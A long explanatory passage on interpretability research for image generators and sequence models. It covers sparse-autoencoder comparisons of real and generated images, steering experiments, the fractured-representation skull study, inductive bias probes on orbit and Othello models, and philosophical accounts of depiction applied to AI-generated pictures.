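People usually name an entry by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. A vision-language model can also write the description. For models that process both pictures and words, *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead names each entry after the vocabulary words that activate it most.

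### Comparing photographs with generated images

Bohacek and colleagues trained their dictionary on DINOv2's activations for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. DINOv2 represents each photograph as 261 vectors, and the sparsity rule allowed five active entries per vector. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can produce quite different dictionaries when training starts from different random numbers. To reduce this variation, the researchers required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations.

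They then took 10,000 pairs of images and captions from LAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web. Four generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, each produced an image for every caption. For each dictionary entry, the score is

sigmoid(mean activation in generated images − mean activation in real images),

where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). Equal means give a score of 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept exaggerated if its score is above 0.9 and suppressed if it is below 0.1. These cutoffs correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in either direction. If an entry for wood texture averaged 0.4 in the real images and 2.8 in the generated ones, for instance, its score would be 0.92. For their plots, the researchers rescaled the difference with a temperature of 0.8, which by the usual convention lowers the cutoff to about 1.8.

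Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included wood texture in the background and palm trees. In all four models, the scores were more extreme for suppression than for exaggeration. This difference was largest in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and smallest in Kandinsky.

The models shared only some of these gaps. Scores for the two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated at 0.82, but Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. All four models failed to reproduce plain white areas on documents, while only Kandinsky left out pans. Kandinsky also suppressed bird feeders, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 suppressed DVD discs, which Kandinsky could draw. The researchers found no clear case of a concept that only one model exaggerated. For example, dark, almost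 solid shadows under animals appeared in all four models' images.

To check the bird feeders and DVD discs, Bohacek and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 prompts for each concept, generated five images per prompt, and looked through the results themselves. The model with the suppressed concept sometimes drew part of the object, such as the string of a feeder or the hole in a disc, but generally not the whole object, which the other model could draw. This is better evidence than the scores alone, because the prompts explicitly asked for the object and people inspected the images. But the paper gives no success rates and reports this check for only two concepts.

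### Why rare concepts are hard to score

Under the formula as written, a rare concept can't score low enough to count as suppressed. Suppose ten of the 10,000 real images show a bird feeder and the matching entry has an activation of 10 in each. Its mean is then 0.01, and if a generator never draws a feeder, the score is sigmoid(−0.01), or 0.4975. Perfect agreement would score 0.5. Since activations are never negative, an entry can score below 0.1 only if its mean over all the real images is at least 2.2. Bohacek and colleagues mention normalization without describing it, and the published scores for uncommon objects presumably depend on that step.

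This uncertainty also affects another of their findings, that concepts rare in the real images tend to have the largest discrepancies. If the normalization compensates for rarity, chance could explain part of this pattern, because an average based on five images is much noisier than one based on 5,000. A generator may also plausibly learn less about concepts that seldom appear in its training data.

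A small discrepancy can also be a bad sign. Among the individual pairs with the smallest differences, the researchers found generated images that seemed to copy templates from the training data, such as repeated outlines of clothing.

### What a missing concept can mean

All the scores depend on how DINOv2 represents the images, so the comparison will miss anything that DINOv2 represents poorly or that has no entry in the dictionary. A low score can also mean that a generator draws an object in an unusual style that activates its entry weakly, even though a viewer would recognize the object. Apart from the researchers' own inspection, nobody counted the objects in the two sets of images.

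Captions are another complication because they leave out much of what the images show. If a caption mentioned only a garden, a model that had learned exactly which images go with each caption would still draw bird feeders in the right proportion of gardens. However, all four generators ran with guidance, which exaggerates the caption's influence, so they may have left out unmentioned details that they had learned. Comparing images made with different amounts of guidance would help show whether details are missing because of guidance or because the models never learned them.

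Further training can also change what appears in generated images. Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained further on people's preferences between images. The dictionary activations of the new version's images were typically closer to those of the real images, and the differences varied less from image to image. Detail may also be missing because the image compressor loses small text.

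A concept that rarely appears in a model's outputs may still be represented inside the model. *MineTheGap* (2025) looks for missing concepts by comparing a set of generated images with a list of more specific prompts. Given the prompt "A photo of a doctor", FLUX.1 Schnell, a newer generator, produced no images of a female doctor, while each of the other three models tested produced at least one. This result shows what FLUX.1 Schnell produces when the prompt doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but it does not establish that the model has no representation of female doctors.

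The four generators that Bohacek and colleagues tested are several generations old, so the gaps they found may not exist in current models. LAION-5B is a skewed sample of the world, so a generator that matched its frequencies would still not produce representative images.

### Dictionaries for a generator's own activations

Researchers can look for a concept inside a generator by training the sparse autoencoder on the generator's activations instead of DINOv2's. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) did this with FLUX.1 Schnell in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. They used a vision-language model to describe what the images that most strongly activated each dictionary entry had in common, then to judge whether other images fitted the description. By this test, dictionary entries were generally easier to interpret than the network's individual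 units.

The researchers also steered the generator by adding an entry's direction to the activations in part of the picture. This often produced the expected change, but only when the prompt was already related to the entry. For example, an entry for anime style affected the picture for "A cartoon" but not the one for "A person". Subtracting a direction could remove only small details. These changes show that FLUX.1 uses at least some of the information in the directions.

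The largest steering test is in *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two fast generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. To make a dress red, its program finds the autoencoder entry whose top image patches best match the difference between the phrases "red dress" and "dress", then adds that entry's direction to the activations in the area of the dress. The benchmark has 1,000 such cases, covering color, material, texture and other properties.

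Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2, a model that compares images with text, to measure how much better the edited area matched the requested phrase. As a reference, they generated a second image from a prompt that asked for the change and used the full difference in activations between the two images as the editing direction. A single entry from the best dictionary achieved 86 percent of the reference's improvement on SANA-Sprint and 78 percent on Nitro-1-PixArt.

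These figures probably overstate how well steering works. SigLIP 2 both selected the entry and scored the result, and the researchers used the steering strength that scored best in each case. The main comparison also doesn't include randomly chosen entries, which might sometimes raise the score by luck when several strengths can be tried. On SANA-Sprint, single entries changed the rest of the picture more than the reference did.

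Most of these dictionaries treat each denoising step separately or use the same entries for all steps. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) designed each entry to follow one feature through the whole process. They recorded activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during denoising. Much of a layer's activation at one point can be predicted from its activation at the previous point, so they subtracted the predictable part and trained the sparse autoencoder on the starting activation plus what remained at each later point.

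Yeung and colleagues tested the method by changing the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points during generation. The five entries that changed most indicated the right point in 60 percent of 1,160 cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing and for a version trained without subtracting the predictable part. The method can therefore help show when a feature enters a picture, but the researchers leave open what the entries mean and whether they cause the changes.

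None of these studies searched Kandinsky's internal representations for bird feeders or Stable Diffusion 1.5's for DVD discs. That would be the direct way to find out whether the suppressed concepts are missing from the models or only from their outputs.

### Unused, split and missing entries

A dictionary's size can be misleading because many entries may never become active. When Shabalin and colleagues trained on FLUX.1's activations without rescaling them, more than 99 percent of the entries never became active. Rescaling reduced the share to below 30 percent. One of Xu and colleagues' dictionaries reproduced 99.97 percent of the variation in the activations using only 1.5 percent of its entries. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers many concepts.

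Entries also don't necessarily match the concepts people use. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) describes two common problems. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several entries, so "striped belly" might become one entry for stripes and another for bellies. In feature absorption, a general entry stays inactive when a more specific entry applies. An entry for dogs might not activate on corgis, for example, if corgis have their own entry. Both problems could distort comparisons between real and generated images. If a generator drew the right number of bird feeders but always of one kind, an entry for another kind would look suppressed.

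Klotz and colleagues compared dictionary entries for CLIP and DINOv2 with people's labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They also made pairs of images that differed in a single property, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matching entries switched on or off. For CLIP, even the best combinations of entries matched the labels much less well than linear probes did, so a good deal of the information the probes could decode had no clear entry. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but, beyond a certain size, responded less reliably to the edited images. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 entries, an eighth as many as the one Bohacek and colleagues used.

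The most worrying result for studies of suppressed concepts comes from artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four sparse autoencoder designs they tested found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, found 43 percent. All four found mainly the most common features, so an autoencoder's dictionary may lack the rare concepts that a generator is most likely to miss.

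Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries for language models while keeping some parts of the dictionaries at or near random values. These dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, such as 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could interpret the entries. High scores on such tests therefore don't prove that training has found the network's own features.

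Random directions did much worse than sparse autoencoder entries on a test of DINOv2 in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). The test was whether the object classes that activate an entry together make up a category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Of 491,520 entries across all layers, only 479, or about one in a thousand, matched a category almost perfectly, compared with six of the same number of random directions. The matches included whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

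### Whether people agree with the names

Bohacek and colleagues named the entries in their examples themselves, after looking at the top images and at maps showing where each entry was active. They report no check by independent raters. When they tried to automate the naming with GPT-4o, it described a ring in the foreground, although the map marked the wooden surface behind it. Explaining the map in more detail didn't help. GPT-4o named the wood texture only after they masked the rest of the picture.

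Other studies have asked people about entries from vision networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of top images was more focused on a single concept. The majority answer agreed with an automatic score 79 percent of the time, and 93.5 percent of the time when the two sets had very different scores. This shows that people can recognize a coherent set of images, but the study didn't test names for the entries. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 participants rated names for 15 entries and preferred those from the paper's method to those from an older one.

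A stricter test is whether a name lets people predict when an entry will be active. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) showed 16 people examples of where two entries were active and asked them to describe each entry, then predict its activity in new images. Most people called one entry "branches" and the other "water", as did a language model working from captions. But people's predictions correlated with the true activations at an average of only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model's predictions. Two entries are far too few to judge a dictionary by, but the result shows that people can agree on a name for an entry and still be unsure which parts of a new image will activate it.

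## Correct outputs without the expected structure: a skull image, planetary orbits and board games

Comparing generated images with real ones can show that objects such as bird feeders are missing. But a network whose outputs are correct may still lack the structure that people see in the data, and comparing outputs won't reveal this. Two studies from 2025 looked for this problem, one in small networks that draw a symmetric skull and the other in models that predict planetary orbits and board game moves.

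### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce identical-looking pictures of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, each drawn by its own network. A visitor chose one or more as parents, and the program produced the next 15 by combining the parents' networks and changing them at random, sometimes adding a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further, and often had no particular target in mind.

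The second network learned the finished skull by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Kumar and colleagues first rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then took a network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's pixels.

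Unlike a typical image generator, each of the two networks receives the coordinates of one pixel and its distance from the center, and returns that pixel's color. Running the network on all 256 × 256 pixels produces the picture. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display those values as a picture. For example, a neuron that computes a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate appears as a vertical band with matching left and right halves. Together, these pictures show what every part of the network does for every input, which nobody can show for a large model.

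In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted through the later ones. Different neurons corresponded to the outline of the skull and to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the image didn't seem to match until the output. The 12 layers before it contained irregular patterns, many of them unlike any part of a skull.

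Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when the network computes the same thing separately in several places, such as once for each half of the skull. They call it entangled when things that should vary independently affect each other. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce both faults, in large models as well as small ones.

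The output can't reveal a fracture, because networks with different internal structures can compute the same function. For example, two networks might both output the distance |x| from a vertical midline. The first has a single neuron that computes |x|, which it multiplies by a weight of 1. The second has one neuron that outputs x on the right side and 0 elsewhere, and another that outputs −x on the left side and 0 elsewhere. It adds the two, each with a weight of 1. Both networks give 2 at x = −2 and x = 2. If one weight is raised to 1.5, the first network gives 3 at both points and stays symmetric, while the second gives 3 at one point and 2 at the other.

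A linear probe wouldn't reveal the difference either, because it could recover |x| without error from both networks. In the second, it only has to add the two neurons.

### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the skulls, gradually changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. Most changes left a recognizable, symmetric skull. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the skull in ways with no obvious meaning.

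A butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder showed the same contrast. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained version, weights that changed the size of the apple also changed its stem.

A network can represent a feature as a combination of many neurons, so single neurons and weights may be the wrong units to examine. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the trained skull network's activations along the directions in which they varied most. The patterns looked slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than those in the evolved network. Changing weights along random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of units, also produced coherent changes in the evolved skull and meaningless distortions in the trained one. These results make it unlikely that the first test missed a tidy representation in the trained network.

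The comparison gives less evidence about why the networks differ. The evolved skull descends from a long series of pictures that people found interesting, including symmetric patterns and then simple faces, before any looked like a skull. Human perception therefore shaped that network at every generation, whereas the trained network received only the final picture. Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery was important. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when given Picbreeder images as fixed targets. This suggests the difference is due more to the fixed target than to gradient descent.

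Each network also draws only one picture. A network trained on a single skull has no examples of mouths opening or eyes closing, so there is little reason to expect it to represent these as separate features. Kumar and colleagues use the picture as an analogy for everything a large model can do, with pixels in place of prompts. But a large model is trained on many faces, and they acknowledge that enough examples might lead it to a unified representation.

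Their evidence from large models consists of outputs. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew a man's hand with an extra thumb on request but failed to do the same for an ape's hand. They interpret this as a sign that the model has two separate procedures for drawing hands, but the failure could have other causes, such as a scarcity of pictures of ape hands in the training data. Outputs are weak evidence either way, since the skull experiment shows that a network's output can be correct everywhere while its representation is fractured.

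Some evidence suggests that larger generators do learn the expected structure. For example, moving a StyleGAN code in one direction changes gloss or color fairly coherently, as described earlier. Kumar and colleagues point out that such studies change a network's inputs or activations, not its weights, so they test something different.

### Can gradient descent find the orderly version?

Later experiments, still in small networks, have changed the search, the architecture and the objective. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures. Changing the weights of one resulting network, which drew a skull, altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most versions still resembled skulls. But no weights specifically opened the mouth or closed the eyes, so the network's structure fell somewhere between those of the two networks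 that Kumar and colleagues had compared.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, changed the architecture. They trained networks by gradient descent, repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and training the rest further. Some of these networks developed partly symmetric internal patterns. To score the networks, they changed each remaining weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull, a butterfly or an apple. The score was the share of weights for which it did.

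The new method scored above zero for all three pictures, while three standard ways of removing the same number of weights scored zero. The best number of layers varied by picture, and networks with more or fewer layers scored lower. Changing a weight that does almost nothing also leaves a skull recognizable, so the score measures how recognizable the picture stays when weights change, not whether a weight controls something meaningful such as the mouth.

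When Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures at once, the orderly structure disappeared. This is only weak evidence against the hope that more examples will automatically unify a representation, because three pictures are very few. Training on thousands of skulls would put much more pressure on a network to represent what skulls have in common.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on the original skull study. During training, a small autoencoder squeezed each neuron's picture into two numbers and tried to rebuild it. The main network then minimized

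error in the butterfly picture + 0.1 × error in rebuilding its neurons' pictures.

A regular pattern is easier to rebuild from two numbers than an irregular one, so the second term favors regular neurons. In the successful runs, more of the neurons were symmetric than under ordinary training, but the results varied with the starting weights. The networks also drew the butterfly's small body a little less accurately.

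Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether such regularity helps a network solve new problems. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. With a standard penalty on large weights, the network took a median of 98,000 training steps to solve 99 percent of the other half. Adding the best version of the autoencoder term cut this to 8,000. They chose the settings by trial and error, and some versions often failed to reach 99 percent. Still, the result suggests that the form of a representation can affect how a network handles new cases.

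*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that conventional training produces fractured and entangled representations, but reports no experiments. None of these studies examined the weights of a large image generator, so the claim that such models have these representations remains a hypothesis. The results from small networks show that gradient descent can find more orderly representations if something besides the output error favors them.

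### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The second study avoids one limit of the skull experiment by training sequence models on millions of examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position.

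The model's predictions for planetary systems it wasn't trained on had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays still.

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics or only how to continue orbits. Astronomers could predict orbits before Newton, using Kepler's description of them as ellipses. In Newton's mechanics, a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities determines a planet's motion as well as other quantities, such as force.

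The researchers developed a test called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data allow several. Unlike the linear probes described earlier, this test doesn't read the model's activations. It gives the model a little extra training, called fine-tuning, and examines how the model extrapolates:

1. Choose the state to test for, here the Newtonian one.
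2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its entries, and compute it for 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to predict that quantity from the sequence of positions.
4. Record the copy's answers for sequences that weren't among the 100 examples.
5. Repeat the process with 100 small datasets, starting from the original model each time.
6. Check whether sequences with similar states received similar answers across the copies, and compare the pattern with that of a simple model that receives the state directly.

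The test measures whether the transformer's answers vary with the state. It doesn't score them as right or wrong, because a hundred examples don't determine the right answer for every other sequence. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

The researchers also tested a quantity from physics, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

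F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the two bodies, and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the model on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that looked up the most similar known states did well with the same data.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. A program then searched for a formula relating the model's answers to the masses and the distance. On five samples of the answers it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

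F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

which doesn't contain the distance at all. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). With the answers of the lookup method, the program found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for this, because all the samples came from one model's answers for the same kind of test system. When answers fit no simple law, a formula search can easily return a different poor fit each time. The result does show that the answers didn't follow Newton's law.

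The force test also requires information that isn't needed to predict orbits. If a planet were twice as heavy but started from the same place at the same speed, its path around a much heavier sun would be practically the same, but the force on it would double. The positions therefore contain almost no information about the planet's mass, and even a perfect predictor of orbits wouldn't need to represent it.

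Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, enough to set the scale. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and recovered the formula F ∝ m₁ / eʳ from it. The force falls with distance, as gravity does, but at the wrong rate, and the formula leaves out one of the masses. Missing information about mass is therefore not the whole explanation.

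General-purpose language models also did badly on a smaller version of the test. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values for each of five systems, but were not told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. All three models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

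### Different boards, same legal moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white tiles on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's own. The trapped tiles then change color. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of sequence model on lists of moves from 20 million games, without including board positions. Each model's top predicted move was legal at least 99 percent of the time.

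For the inductive bias probe, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned copies of each model on 100 labeled sequences of moves. A model that extrapolates from the board should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same board, and independent answers to sequences that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for same-board sequences and 0.62 for different-board sequences. A transformer with random starting weights, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning from the games hadn't made the trained transformer's answers follow the board more closely.

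One possible reason is that predicting the next move doesn't require all the information on the board. Take a single row of six squares with Black to move:

| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Squares 1 to 6 | empty, white, black, black, black, empty | empty, white, black, white, black, empty |
| Legal moves for Black | square 1 | square 1 |
| Is Black ahead? | yes, 3 to 1 | no, 2 to 2 |
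| Legal replies for White after Black plays square 1 | none | square 6 |

A player would immediately see that these positions differ. But the correct prediction for Black's next move is the same in both, so a model can represent them identically without increasing its loss on that move, much as an image compressor can omit a thin pen stroke with almost no increase in pixel error. The difference matters only one move later, when White has a legal reply in one position and not in the other.

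To see whether the models merge boards in this way, Vafa and colleagues split the score for telling different boards apart into two parts. One covers pairs of boards with the same legal moves, and the other covers pairs with different legal moves:

| Model | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
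| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five models were worse at separating boards with the same legal moves than boards with different legal moves. The scores in the first column are still well above zero, so the models didn't treat boards with the same legal moves as identical. Such boards may also have more tiles in common, which could account for part of the gap.

A second experiment partly avoids that problem. The researchers fine-tuned models to reproduce the whole board from the list of moves. The Mamba models often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. Their mistakes therefore tended not to affect the information needed for the next move.

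### Structure that a model holds but doesn't use

A poor score on the inductive bias probe doesn't prove that a model lacks the structure. The board could be decodable from the model's representations but have little influence on what the model learns next. When the model is trained on 100 random labels that don't require it to use the board, it may rely on something else, such as the order of the moves.

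There is good evidence that Othello models do represent the board. Earlier studies, which both Kumar and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues cite, found that simple probes could read the board's state from the activations of a model trained only on moves. The results depended on whether the researchers classified tiles by color or according to whose turn it was.

The design of some of the models supports the same conclusion. The RNN has the largest gap in the table, yet it reads each move once and carries forward only a summary of the game so far. To keep choosing legal moves, it must retain in that summary the differences between boards that will matter later, even if they don't affect the next move.

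The most direct evidence comes from further tests in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the models on meaningful properties of the board instead of random labels. One property was which color had more tiles, the kind of difference that separates the two positions in the example. The pretrained transformer predicted this with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights. For which half of the board held more black tiles, accuracy was 96.5 and 85.5 percent, respectively. Pretraining had evidently given the transformer useful information about the board, although its scores on the inductive bias probe were no better than those of the untrained one.

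Fine-tuning might also have damaged an existing representation, but this seems unlikely to explain much, because the transformer's scores changed little when the researchers varied fine-tuning from 10 to 500 steps. Vafa and colleagues found that models with better probe scores generally did better on the meaningful tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and the measure. The probe therefore seems to measure something useful in practice, but not whether the model represents the board.

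Even if a probe can decode the board from a model, the model may not have a general understanding of the rules. Both papers cite a 2024 analysis of an Othello model that found a large collection of local rules. One of them applied only when a player had just placed a tile on a particular square and two particular neighboring squares were occupied. A person learns one rule for trapping tiles and applies it everywhere on the board. The model computes the same principle separately in many places, similar to the fractured skull, and a probe for the board state would not detect this.

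The orbit results are harder to interpret because Vafa and colleagues didn't look for distance or velocity in the transformer's activations. Linear probes recovered speed and the strength of gravity from the video generators discussed earlier, so similar quantities might well be decodable here. The distance between a planet and its sun can also be calculated directly from the coordinates the model receives. The model therefore had the information it needed to learn how force changes with distance, but after fine-tuning it didn't apply the right relationship.

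## When can a model's output be said to depict the world?

The orbit model in the previous section predicted the positions of planets almost without error, but after extra training it was wrong about the forces on them. Its outputs supported some claims about the solar system and not others. The same is true of generated pictures and videos, and someone who calls an image "a realistic picture of London" can be making several claims at once.

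### Four claims about one street scene

Suppose someone asks an image generator for Baker Street in London on a wet evening and gets a picture with shopfronts, a red bus and a cyclist. At least four claims about it could be true, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It looks like a street | viewers' judgments | a low training loss |
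| It is a picture of Baker Street | how the picture came about, and perhaps what its maker meant it to show | a close likeness |
| It is typical of its kind | many generated pictures and a fair sample of real scenes | one ordinary-looking picture |
| Events in it would unfold as they do in the world | measured outcomes after changes in the scene | a video that looks natural |

The claims are largely independent. A child's drawing can be a picture of Baker Street without looking much like it, and a driving simulator with crude graphics can give the right stopping distances.

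Whether a picture is typical depends on how it compares with a whole population. Suppose a bus is visible on Baker Street at 20 percent of randomly chosen moments. If a generator matched this rate, usually between 12 and 28 of 100 pictures would include a bus. If 85 do, the generator exaggerates buses, even though no single picture looks wrong. Bohacek and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they searched for suppressed and exaggerated concepts. The choice of population also matters, because people who photograph London may wait for a bus to come by. A generator could match their photographs and still misrepresent how often buses are on the street.

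To test behavior, someone has to change the scene and measure the result. If the cyclist brakes, then roughly

braking distance = speed² / (2 × friction × gravity).

With a friction coefficient of 0.4, which is plausible for a wet road, a cyclist braking from 5 meters per second stops in about 3.2 meters, and one braking from 10 meters per second stops in about 12.7 meters. A video that shows the faster cyclist stopping in 7 meters might still look fine to every viewer.

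### What makes something a picture of Baker Street

Philosophers call the relation between a picture and its subject depiction. Resemblance alone can't explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) recounts Nelson Goodman's objection that resemblance runs in both directions. Baker Street resembles a picture of it as much as the picture resembles the street, but the street doesn't depict anything. Two copies of the picture also resemble each other more than either resembles the street, yet neither copy depicts the other.

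Richard Wollheim's account of depiction starts from seeing-in, the experience of seeing a thing in a marked surface while remaining aware of the surface. Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, gives two cases in which seeing-in isn't enough for depiction. A viewer may see a friend's face in a portrait by Pontormo, but the portrait depicts the Florentine nobleman who sat for it. A chance stain on a wall may look like an object without being a picture of it. Wollheim therefore added a standard of correctness, under which a surface depicts an object only if viewers can see the object in it and the maker intended them to.

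Newall accepts this standard for paintings and drawings but not for photographs, which depict whatever was in front of the camera. A camera that goes off by accident still takes a picture of what it was pointing at, and a relative who moves into the frame is in the photograph even if the photographer didn't want them there.

Newall argues that both standards reflect the information each kind of picture conveys reliably. Medical researchers have suggested that the model for Rembrandt's *Bathsheba* had breast cancer, judging by the shape of the painted breast. Newall objects that painters invent and leave out details, so a painting is poor evidence about anything the painter didn't mean to record. A doctor diagnosing a patient from pictures would prefer a layperson's photographs to an artist's drawings.

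The generated street scene doesn't easily fit either standard, because no camera recorded it and the person who typed the prompt didn't choose the crack in the shopfront. It may still depict a street, though whether it depicts a particular street is harder to settle. The encyclopedia distinguishes portraits from genre pictures, which show a kind of thing but no particular one. It also describes John Hyman's view that resemblance helps explain how a picture presents its subject, but not which individual the picture refers to.

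### Photographs and prompts

Photographs seem to connect us more directly to particular things than paintings do. In *Transparent Pictures*, Kendall Walton (1984) argued that someone who looks at a photograph of Abraham Lincoln literally sees Lincoln. If Lincoln had been smiling, the photograph would have shown a smile whatever the photographer believed. A painting depends on its subject through the painter's beliefs, so a painter who misremembered Lincoln as not smiling would have left the smile out.

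This kind of dependence can't be sufficient for seeing. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton takes up Edwin Martin's objection that seismograph traces and footprints are produced just as mechanically, yet nobody sees an earthquake through a seismograph's trace. In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin propose that the process must also carry information about where the object is relative to the viewer. Looking in a mirror meets this condition, but looking at a photograph doesn't, because the image stays the same when the viewer carries it across the room.

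Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, asked whether prompted images depend on their subjects as photographs do. Magnus prompted a version of Stable Diffusion for a historically accurate portrait of Lincoln in a funny hat and kept the first result, which looked like Lincoln. The face in the picture depended on Lincoln's real face, not on what Magnus or the engineers believed about it. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the training photographs would have shown that, and the generated nose would probably have looked different.

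Magnus still denies that looking at the picture is like seeing Lincoln in a photograph, because of another condition in Walton's essay. People who go by sight may mistake a house for a barn, which looks similar, while people who go by a verbal description may mistake it for a horse or a hearse, because the words are similar. Prompted images are open to both kinds of mistake, but photographs only to the visual kind. When Magnus spelled the name "Ehbruham Lynkon", the resulting face wasn't much like Lincoln's. In the blog post *AI can't let me see Karl Marx*, Magnus reports that Midjourney produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a doorknob and a scruffy man in glasses from the prompt "karl marks".

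These mistakes are only part of the difference between prompted images and photographs. A generator trained only on photographs of Lincoln, with no text prompt, would make no spelling mistakes, but it would still be odd to say that people see Lincoln in its pictures. Magnus also observes that nobody can match the pixels of a generated face to points on Lincoln's face at a particular time, which seems more important to methodical comparison.

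Cohen and Meskin define information as an objective probabilistic link, which helps to say what is missing. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm. Suppose a door on Baker Street was equally likely to be green or red when people took the training photographs. Suppose also that the generator draws it green 90 percent of the time if it was green, and 10 percent if it was red. A green door in the picture then raises the probability that the real door was green from 50 to 90 percent.

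Suppose the generator adds a parked van to 40 percent of its pictures, whether or not a van was there on the evening in question. A van in the picture then doesn't make it any more or less likely that a real van was there. So the picture carries information about the door but none about the van, and a viewer can't tell which is which by looking. A photograph taken that evening would carry information about both.

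Handmade pictures can have the same mixture. Catharine Abell points out that someone facing a mountain may draw it using a stock formula for mountains, in which case the drawing's features needn't depend on the mountain's.

### Intended pictures and pictures nobody intended

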